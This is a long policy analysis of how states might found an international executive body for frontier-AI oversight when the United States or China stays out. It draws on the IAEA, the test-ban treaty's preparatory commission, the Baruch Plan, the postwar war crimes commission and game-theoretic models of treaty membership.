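# Designing multinational executive bodies for technology oversight when a major rival power declines membership

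## What an executive body does and what a refusal to join changes

International organisations mostly debate, study and recommend. A smaller group, called executive bodies, can act on their own decisions. Depending on the body, they can send inspectors into factories, open criminal investigations or order a government to change its conduct. Examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW); and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

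Such bodies have often had to start or continue without a major power as a member. The People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984, more than 25 years after the agency started work, and the United States, China and Russia are still not members of the ICC. Governments that want international oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now face the same difficulty. Companies in the United States and China build most of those systems, and in autumn 2026 neither government signed either of two international declarations on controlling them. In this report, a body's "absent power" is a major power that declines to join it. How much its absence harms the body depends on what the body would have needed from it.

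### Advising, acting and the organs that do each

A practical test of whether a body is executive or advisory is whether it can act without new permission from the state concerned. A government that ignores a UN General Assembly recommendation breaks no legal duty. But a state that joins the OPCW agrees to admit its inspectors, so it is in breach if it later keeps them out.

An executive body's powers usually stop well short of force. It can investigate, make a finding and report it to governments that can do more. The IAEA, for example, cannot shut down a reactor, and the ICC has no police and relies on states to make its arrests.

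Most of these bodies divide their work among similar organs. All member states typically meet once a year to approve the budget, fill the main offices and settle broad policy. An executive council, made up of a smaller group of member states, takes decisions between those meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff under a director-general and includes the inspectors. In a criminal court, a prosecutor and investigators do the equivalent of the inspectors' work.

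| Organ | IAEA | OPCW | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | General Conference | Conference of the States Parties | Assembly of States Parties |
| Executive council | Board of Governors, 35 states | Executive Council, 41 states | None; judges authorise the main steps in a case |
| Permanent staff | Secretariat under a Director General | Technical Secretariat under a Director-General | Registry under a Registrar |
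| Field work | Safeguards inspectors | Inspectorate | Prosecutor and investigators |

Most of the politics happens in the council. At the IAEA, inspectors report their findings, but the Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed in its obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. At the ICC, by contrast, the Prosecutor can propose an investigation without any government's request, and a panel of judges decides whether to allow it. A power that stays out of an IAEA-type body therefore gives up a vote on individual cases, while one that stays out of the ICC gives up less, mainly its say in choosing the judges and the Prosecutor.

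### Why the body cannot reach a non-member

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". China and Russia are parties to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law, and no major power disputes this rule. A state that has not joined an executive body therefore acquires no duties from others joining, however many do.

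A state that refuses to join can still be bound in a few narrow ways. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can accept a specific obligation in writing (Article 35), or a treaty rule can become custom over time and bind all states (Article 38). The Security Council can also impose duties on any UN member, and in 2005 it referred the situation in Darfur to the ICC although Sudan had not joined the court. This route is of little use against the United States, China or Russia, because each can veto the resolution.

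The most direct loss when a state refuses to join is access, because inspectors may enter only where a state has agreed to let them in. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors there see only the facilities and material covered by separate, limited agreements. Private ownership of the technology does not remove the problem, because a government can stop its companies from admitting foreign inspectors. The Trump administration blocked American AI laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Since Britain is a close American ally, a new body without American membership could hardly count on better treatment.

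When a major power refuses to join, the body loses evidence because it has less access and because it may receive less intelligence. The major powers own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, known in arms control as national technical means, that few secretariats could afford. A power outside the body has less reason than a member to share what it learns from these tools, and may prefer that the body not know.

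Money and staff are easier to replace, up to a point. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which other members could replace only with some difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves the OPCW's inspector and professional posts for citizens of member states. If an AI body adopted the same rule and the United States stayed out, the rule would exclude many of the engineers who have trained a frontier model.

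The loss of legitimacy is the hardest to measure. The absent power can portray the body as a club of its rivals, and smaller states that dislike inspection can cite that power's refusal to justify their own.

Article 34 does not shield all of the absent state's nationals, though. Members keep their authority over their own territory and can exercise it jointly. The ICC can try a citizen of a non-member for a crime committed on a member's soil, a power the United States has objected to since the court's founding. By the same logic, members of an AI body could set conditions for any model sold in their markets, wherever its developer trained it.

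### Four ways of staying out

A power may refuse to join a body at its founding. China voted against the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, in 1998 and has never signed it. The court began without Chinese money, judges or commitments.

A power may also sign a treaty but fail to ratify it, meaning that it never formally accepts the treaty as binding. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not become a party. The failure to ratify did more damage in this case than an outright refusal would do to most bodies, because the treaty cannot enter into force and bind its members until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it.

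A power that joins and later leaves differs from one that never joins, because the body keeps the authority it established while that power was a member. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Council of Europe on 15 March 2022, and the other members expelled it the next day. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless kept jurisdiction over acts Russia committed up to 16 September 2022. It could still rule on those cases, though Russia was unlikely to comply.

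Finally, a power may take part without joining. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting on AI safety in November 2026, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration is political and offered no membership to refuse, but the position is familiar from treaty conferences, where a power can listen and lobby without taking on any obligations.

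### The Norway-Finland call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish President, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The official text's three requests include a call for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

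The last request is for the UN's member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Finnish list has 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland (both president and prime minister), Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The difference could come from a late signature, since the call was open to new endorsements, or from counting Finland twice. She also listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the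 large AI powers that had not signed.

The signatories may not have asked for an executive body, although the headlines suggested they had. An institution can set standards just by publishing them and convene states just by acting as a forum, so neither function requires executive powers. Whether the proposed institution would have them depends on its role in verification, meaning checks by inspection, measurement or records on whether states do what they have agreed. The text says the institution should "enable" verification, which it could do by writing test methods for national agencies, without employing inspectors. Stanciuc paraphrased this as verifying compliance, which is a much stronger role. Støre also suggested a stronger role when he compared the proposal to the IAEA, as reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments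 that would object to an AI inspectorate could still sign the text as written, which may partly explain why so many did.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In a letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower and more concrete design. CNA reported that this body would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The Commission's president had signed the September call, but a few days before the scientists' letter the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

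### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The next text came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. France published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. This time companies signed alongside governments, and the promises are more detailed than those of September. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

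The declaration is a weaker step towards an executive body than the September call. It leaves oversight with "competent national authorities". Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them much discretion. On incident reporting, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The preamble cites the September call as groundwork, but the declaration does not repeat the call's request for an institution. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks teeth, and also noted the lack of shared risk limits.

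Government pages disagree about whether six or nine states signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three attended the meeting, according to the French communiqué relayed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The declaration stayed open, so they may have signed after Canada posted its list, or a Dutch official may have copied the attendance list. Six is the safe count because both pages include those states.

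The wording also differs. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas in which the signatories want urgent results, while the Canadian version does not include the word. The practical difference is small, because the word appears in none of the commitments in the full Dutch text, but it suggests that the word was sensitive.

Of the September countries, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on either Paris list. Germany, Spain and Singapore are among those on neither. France moved the other way, hosting in November after not signing in September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. On 12 November, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), whose subjects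 include international governance.

Company signatures matter more when the companies' home government has not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, while Google and Meta did not sign. A body could therefore get some access to American models from willing firms. The earlier block on sharing models with Britain shows how quickly Washington could end that access.

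### What Washington and Beijing object to

The two governments gave different reasons for staying out of the September call. In his speech to the United Nations that month, Donald Trump said Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The Irish Times, which reported both remarks, observed that the Norway-Finland institution sounds much like the scheme Trump had in mind. Trump gave a second reason after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which produced a channel for warnings about AI incidents and little else on the subject: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

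The right response depends on which of these reasons matters more, and the public statements do not make that clear. If the United States is declining mainly to protect its lead, a shrinking lead or an offer that protects commercial secrets could change its decision. Neither would resolve an objection in principle to global governance.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that the UN had an important role, and called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, a criticism of Pax Silica, the American project to make Western supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. Beijing is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. It thus presents itself as open to international oversight, provided that this sits within the UN and no coalition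 writes the rules without China.

A founder would struggle to satisfy both capitals. The United States could block a UN framework that really worked by consensus. A coalition that went ahead without consensus would avoid that block, but it would be what Fu calls a "small circle". Singapore's prime minister signed the September call, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, favours exploring the UN route, with a framework convention on AI safeguards like the one on climate change. The call asks UN member states in general for an institution and does not specify how many of them would have to agree before work could begin.

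## Deciding whether to start without the absent power

Governments that want an executive body but cannot persuade a major power to join have three options. They can wait for that power to change its mind, found the body with the willing states, or begin with a narrower task that does not depend on the absent power.

Waiting is reasonable only if the body could do little good without the absent power and that power might join before the harm arrives. Starting with fewer members is reasonable if they would gain from restraining themselves even if the absent power did not restrain itself. A narrower task is worth starting if the members would want its results whether or not the absent power joined. For instance, a shared register of AI incidents would help the states that report to it even if the United States stayed out, though less so if most incidents happened in American laboratories.

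Governments can combine these options. The states behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have waited thirty years for it to enter into force, and have built and run its monitoring stations in the meantime. Drafters can also commit governments to waiting without quite intending to, by writing a treaty that cannot take effect until one particular state ratifies it.

### Harms that add up and harms that one outsider can cause

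How much a body can achieve without a major power depends first on the harm its founders want to prevent. Each state that shows restraint reduces some kinds of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway does not emit reduces global warming by the same amount whatever China does. Other harms can come from a single outsider. A country that still has polio can reinfect the rest, so eradication requires every country to eliminate the disease. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett calls these problems "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". His category of "single best efforts" covers what one state or a few can supply for everyone.

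Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* covers four risks, which Parson (2007) lists in *The Big One* as asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. They differ in how many actors it takes to cause or prevent them. Only climate change clearly depends on combined restraint. One laboratory could cause an accelerator accident, and one group could release a pathogen. A single state with the right rockets could protect everyone from an asteroid, so a rival's absence would hardly matter.

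Restraint by some states can lower the chance of a harm even when a single source is enough to cause it, so the line between harms that add up and harms from a single source is not sharp. Suppose ten states each run an independent 1% risk per year of causing a global disaster. The combined risk is about 9.6%, and it falls to 1% if nine states stop. Starting without the tenth state is then clearly worthwhile. But if each state runs a 90% risk, the same nine can only reduce the total from near certainty to 90%. Founders therefore need at least a rough estimate of how likely the absent power is to cause the disaster by itself. If it hosts most of the dangerous activity, its share of the risk will be far more than a tenth.

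A partial coalition could reduce some harms from AI, such as fraud and routine hacking, which grow with the number of poorly guarded systems in use. Other harms might spread everywhere from one country, such as those from a system that escaped its developer's control or a dangerous model that anyone could download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this second kind of harm. It treats American and Chinese participation as key and makes the two powers the first members of its executive council. By separating the two kinds of harm, founders may be able to start work on fraud and hacking while still negotiating over the rest.

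### How many states will join

Even when each state's restraint reduces a harm, a state outside the treaty can benefit without contributing, which economists call free-riding. No court or police force can make a state join a treaty. Barrett (1994) started from that point in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and modelled how many states would choose to join.

The model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) has three stages. States first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, choosing whatever gives them the highest joint payoff. Finally, each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that members always comply, so the only remaining problem is getting states to join.

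In a model with ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. If a body's *k* members all restrain themselves, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. With three members, each would lose 0.5, so members benefit from restraint only if there are at least four of them.

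| Members showing restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) | 9 |

Only a group of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they abandon restraint and every state gets 0. The state that left was getting 0.5 as a member. If a state leaves a group of five, the other four carry on, and its payoff rises from 1.5 to 4. Larger groups lose members for the same reason until four remain. No outsider wants to become the fifth member, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5.

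In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state. Here that is 3.5 divided by 1, so the stable number is four. A group of this size leaves most of the possible gain unrealized. The ten states together receive 26 (0.5 for each of the four members and 4 for each of the six outsiders), compared with 65 if all ten took part.

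Barrett also found that large groups are stable only when there is little to gain. If the cost of restraint rises from 3.5 to 9.5, nobody benefits until all ten states join. Full membership is then stable because one departure would end the arrangement, but the total gain is only 5. Stable groups are also small in related models. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* puts the limit at three members in the basic model of environmental treaties, although the stable group can be much larger when the model includes trade.

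Since the ten states are identical, the model does not predict which of them will join. But if they decide one after another, the first six stay out and the last four have to join, because otherwise nothing happens. A state therefore benefits from refusing early if the others believe it. When a major power announces at the outset that it will never take part, the announcement may be partly a bargaining move.

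A major power does not fit the assumption that all states are equal. Suppose one large state's restraint gives every state 6.4, restraint by each of the other nine gives every state only 0.4, and each state that restrains itself still gives up 3.5. Without the large state, the others gain from restraint only if all nine take part, and then by just 0.1 each. If the large state accounts for slightly more of the total benefit, no group without it can gain.

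This result assumes that the smaller states' costs are as high as before. If each state's cost of providing its 0.4 is only 1.4, the ratio of cost to benefit is again 3.5 and four of them are enough, though each gains only 0.2. The lower cost may often be more realistic, because a country with few AI laboratories gives up little by restricting them. In that case, willing states can start without the absent power, but they should not expect to remove much of the harm.

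The assumption that benefits add up fails when one outsider can cause the harm alone. Suppose each of the ten states receives 10 if all of them show restraint and nothing if any of them does not. If only nine joined, each would give up 3.5 and get nothing in return. Once all ten have joined, though, none of them wants to leave, because its payoff would drop from 6.5 to 0. The problem is then mostly trust, since each state needs to know that the others are complying. That is a good argument for inspections and for a treaty that takes effect only after every important state has ratified it.

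The argument fails if the major power doubts that the harm is real or expects to gain by getting ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of this gap.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 most of the states negotiating over nuclear weapons agreed on a powerful international authority but never founded it. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal on 14 June to the twelve-state United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy them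 once the controls were in place.

According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which enriched uranium for the American bomb programme, Baruch built on an earlier American report and added specific penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. The treaty would have required states to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification and kept the Security Council veto.

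The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

After months of deadlock, Baruch pressed for a vote. Most of the twelve states opposed holding one immediately, and Time's *Atomic Age* described his response as his first concession. On 20 December, after a Canadian compromise, ten states accepted the plan in principle and Poland abstained. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. On 30 December, ten states approved the commission's full report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.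 By Time's count, the process had taken 28 weeks and 82 meetings.

A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), recorded Gromyko's main objections on the day of the final vote. He said that the report did not place the control system specifically under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first. The *New York Herald Tribune*'s account, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the ban on vetoing punishments crucial and noted that Baruch had insisted on it.

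The majority's ten votes achieved little, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. By early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", in the words of the US Department of Energy's *International Control*. The United States kept enlarging its arsenal, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Soviet documents give some reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have joined even if Baruch had given way on the veto. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. If that is right, conceding the veto would have taken away an argument Gromyko used but would not have changed his government's answer.

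The ten states could hardly have founded the full authority by themselves. The Soviet Union could have built a bomb in secret outside it, and the United States would not have surrendered its weapons to a body that could not inspect its main rival. The ten might have managed a narrower arrangement, such as inspecting one another's civil reactors. Governments later adopted that approach with the IAEA, which began work in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a founding member and did not own or manage national nuclear industries. The eleven years without inspections did harm, because by then Britain had the bomb as well.

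### Who can stop a treaty from taking effect

Founders largely decide whether to start without the absent power when they write the entry-into-force clause, which sets out the ratifications a treaty needs to take effect. In Barrett's model, the stable number of members can serve as the minimum number of ratifications, so that no state is bound to restrain itself until enough others have joined. He observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum. The clause may therefore do more in practice to help states coordinate than to prevent free-riding.

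Five treaties show how differently drafters have used the clause.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Who could block it | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute (1956) | 18 states, including three of Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States | Any three of those five | July 1957 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | 11 parties with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | Parties with more than a third of consumption | January 1989 |
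| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | No single state | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list | Any one of the 44 | Not in force |
| Rome Statute (1998) | Any 60 states | No single state | July 2002 |

If a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, willing states can go ahead without a hesitant power, and the deadline can also press that power to join. The 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in October 1996, set the treaty to take effect on 29 April 1997. The United States ratified four days before that date, and Russia followed in November. The Rome Statute had a similar clause but no such effect, and the International Criminal Court opened without the United States, China or Russia. A deadline probably helps only when the absent power would lose something by missing it.

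The IAEA's founders designed it so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block its creation alone, but it also could not start with only small states.

The Montreal Protocol's rule measures how much of the problem the members account for, which suits a harm that grows with each country's contribution. A comparable AI treaty could count compute, the chip capacity that companies use to train and run models, but with a two-thirds threshold, any state with more than a third of the world's compute could keep the treaty from taking effect by staying out. The ozone negotiators also had an easier task than most. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted, and that the threat of trade sanctions deterred states from staying outside.

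The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty goes furthest in making a start depend on absent powers. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia, among others, did not want to give up testing for good while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. Their worry was reasonable, because one state's test can give its rivals a reason to resume their own.

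Critics feared at the time that requiring all 44 listed states to ratify would endanger the treaty itself, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). India blocked consensus at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states had negotiated the text, so the Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty with India still on the list, which gave India a veto over the treaty's entry into force, although India had already said that it would not sign.

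Thirty years later, the nuclear test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the treaty to 179 parties, but its ban does not yet bind any of them.

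A list of this kind also lets each absent state use the others' absence as an excuse. Russia revoked its ratification to match the American position, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains, and now blames Washington for the delay. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That would remove the excuse for those three, but six other states would still have to ratify.

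The states that have ratified cannot shorten the list of required states, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force. They hold regular conferences to encourage ratification, the fourteenth in 2025. An AI treaty that likewise required ratification by the United States and China would give each a permanent veto over its entry into force. Drafters who want to name essential states could limit that veto by adding a date after which the willing states may proceed without them.

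### How the test-ban organisation works without a treaty in force

In November 1996 the test ban's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to get the verification system ready, without waiting for all 44 states to ratify. The Commission already uses the initials of the permanent organisation, CTBTO, which will be created only when the treaty enters into force.

The signatories established the Preparatory Commission in a text annexed to their own resolution, separate from the resolution by which the UN General Assembly (1996) had adopted the treaty in September. The text gives the Commission "standing as an international organization", with the authority to make agreements, and opens membership to every state that signs the treaty. The United States and China are therefore full members that vote and owe contributions, although neither has ratified. Russia also remains a member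 because it withdrew its ratification but not its signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and are not members.

The signatories did not give the Preparatory Commission an expiry date. It continues until the end of the first conference of the treaty's parties, which cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. The Commission has therefore lasted three decades, though its founders presumably expected it to last a few years. No member can veto its decisions, since a two-thirds majority can settle matters of substance if a last day of talks fails to produce consensus.

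The Preparatory Commission has narrower powers than the organisation it is preparing. It may run the treaty's monitoring stations and data centre provisionally, and it had certified 293 stations by the end of 2025 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). It may only prepare for on-site inspections, by writing a manual, training inspectors and testing equipment. It planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. If its instruments detected a suspicious explosion, it could give the data to its members but could not demand entry to the site. The executive council that would decide on an inspection does not exist yet.

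Even the monitoring depends on separate agreements with host countries, which exempt the Preparatory Commission from local taxes and customs duties. Without them, spare parts can get stuck at the border. Some 89 countries host stations or laboratories, but only 42 had agreements in force at the end of 2025. The Commission had signed agreements with eight more and was still negotiating with others.

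Founders of an AI body could copy several of these arrangements, including membership on signature, shared costs and the lack of an expiry date. They would find it harder to replicate the monitoring. An underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so stations in member states can detect a test in a country that never signed. Training an AI model produces no signal as easy to recognise from abroad. A preparatory body for AI would probably have to start with testing methods, incident reports and models that companies submitted voluntarily.

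The record on testing is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the treaty. AP reports that states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them by North Korea, which has not signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association (2025) credits the treaty with establishing a global norm against testing. But some of the restraint began before the treaty. The United States has not tested since 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature.

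That restraint has recently looked less secure. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing because, he said, Russia and China were testing secretly. Both countries deny this. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did first. The Preparatory Commission can detect even relatively small explosions, according to Floyd, but it has no legal power to prevent them.

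Money is a more immediate constraint. The Preparatory Commission employs 325 people on fixed-term contracts and spends about 80% of its budget on verification, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, with no increase for inflation. Many of its instruments are reaching the end of their working lives. Members let it keep $12.4 million from an earlier surplus, most of which will go to maintaining the stations.

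Late payment makes this worse. By the end of 2025 the Preparatory Commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from more than 93% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. In August 2026 the European Union urged the debtors, without naming them, to pay "without further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

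The main sanction is that a member loses its vote if it has not paid within 365 days of receiving the bill. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget. Officials in Vienna told The Washington Times (2007) that they might be unable to complete the monitoring network without the money, and that other countries might start withholding their own payments. Losing a vote in a body whose treaty it has not ratified is a mild penalty for a large contributor.

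Some Americans would like Washington to reconsider its support. A commentary from the Hudson Institute argues that many arms control measures fail to hold violators to account, and counts the Preparatory Commission among the "tired tools" of an earlier period. The Preparatory Commission gained its largest contributor by admitting the United States on signature alone, but Congress or a president could cut off the money for a treaty that the Senate has already rejected.

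## The postwar prosecution commissions, with and without the Soviet Union

Seventeen governments founded the United Nations War Crimes Commission in 1943 without needing anyone's ratification. "United Nations" was then the name of the wartime alliance against Germany, Italy and Japan. The Commission received accusations of war crimes from its member governments, decided which were strong enough to justify a trial, and sent lists of suspects to the armies that could arrest them. The Soviet Union never joined, although German forces had killed millions of civilians and prisoners on its territory. In 1945 it joined the body that prosecuted Germany's leaders at Nuremberg, so we can compare how the same government responded to two different designs.

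### The demand for seven more seats

Britain's Lord Chancellor, Lord Simon, announced the plan for a commission on 7 October 1942, but the founding meeting took place a year later. Much of the delay came from negotiations with Moscow. Britain had annoyed the Soviet government by consulting it only at the last moment, according to Kochavi's *United Nations War Crimes Commission*. Moscow replied favourably in January 1943, then objected to separate seats for Britain's dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire such as Australia and Canada. On 27 July it offered to accept the dominions, India and Burma if seven Soviet republics also had seats: Ukraine, Byelorussia, Moldavia, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and the Karelo-Finnish Republic.

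Moscow argued that these republics had taken an active part in the war, but Kochavi thinks its real purpose was political. The Soviet Union had annexed the three Baltic states in 1940, and giving them seats would have implied that its allies accepted the annexation. It would also have set a precedent for extra Soviet seats in later organisations. Britain refused, and Moscow did not respond to the invitation to the founding meeting.

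The Soviet complaint had some basis. Britain and countries of its empire made up six of the seventeen founding governments. With the seven republics and a seat of its own, the Soviet Union would have had eight of 25 votes. Britain could answer that Australia and Canada, unlike the Soviet republics, ran their own foreign policies, but India did not.

Plesch and Sattler's *A New Paradigm of Customary International Criminal Law* gives other reasons for the Soviet absence. Moscow thought the Commission's mandate too narrow because it did not treat the preparation of aggressive war as a crime. It also resented Britain's refusal to charge Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who had flown to Scotland in 1941. These grievances may have mattered, but in later messages the two sides kept returning to the question of seats. In May 1946 most members of the Commission were prepared to offer three, for the Soviet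 Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia, as in the new United Nations Organisation. The Soviet reply arrived in January 1947 and repeated the original demand. Moscow had accepted three seats in the General Assembly, so by then it probably saw little to gain from joining the Commission.

### The founding meeting of October 1943

Simon opened the meeting at the Foreign Office in London on 20 October 1943. He said the Soviet government agreed with the Commission's aims and that the points still in dispute need not stop the others from founding it.

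The delegates tried to leave room for the Soviet Union, which had proposed that the chair rotate among Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Several delegates preferred a British chairman for practical reasons, and the Dutch and French said that any rotation should include the smaller states. China's ambassador, Wellington Koo, asked the meeting not to decide against the Soviet proposal in the Soviets' absence, so the delegates left the matter to the Commission. They approved a British secretary-general but left the other posts open, partly because the Soviet government might have views on them. These gestures were easy for the founders to make, and none of them dealt with the dispute over seats.

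The founders of the United Nations War Crimes Commission recorded its creation only in the minutes of their meeting, without a treaty. In its official history (1948), the Commission inferred its right to own property and sign contracts from the decision to give it a secretariat. British legislation later granted it immunity from lawsuits. Working without a treaty saved time but left members with no written duty to hand over suspects or documents.

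Ten days after the meeting, the Soviet Union joined Britain and the United States in the Moscow Declaration. The three powers promised to send Germans accused of atrocities back to the countries where the crimes took place, and to compile lists of suspects from all those countries, "especially the invaded parts of the Soviet Union". The Soviet Union therefore supported the policy but stayed out of the body that compiled most of the lists.

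### Officers, money and committees

The members elected Sir Cecil Hurst as chairman in January 1944 and never adopted the Soviet plan for rotation. Hurst had been legal adviser to the Foreign Office and president of the Permanent Court of International Justice. He had a second vote in a tie.

The secretariat began with a secretary-general and three clerks, and had no lawyer until March 1945. Most national delegates had other jobs and could work for the Commission only part-time.

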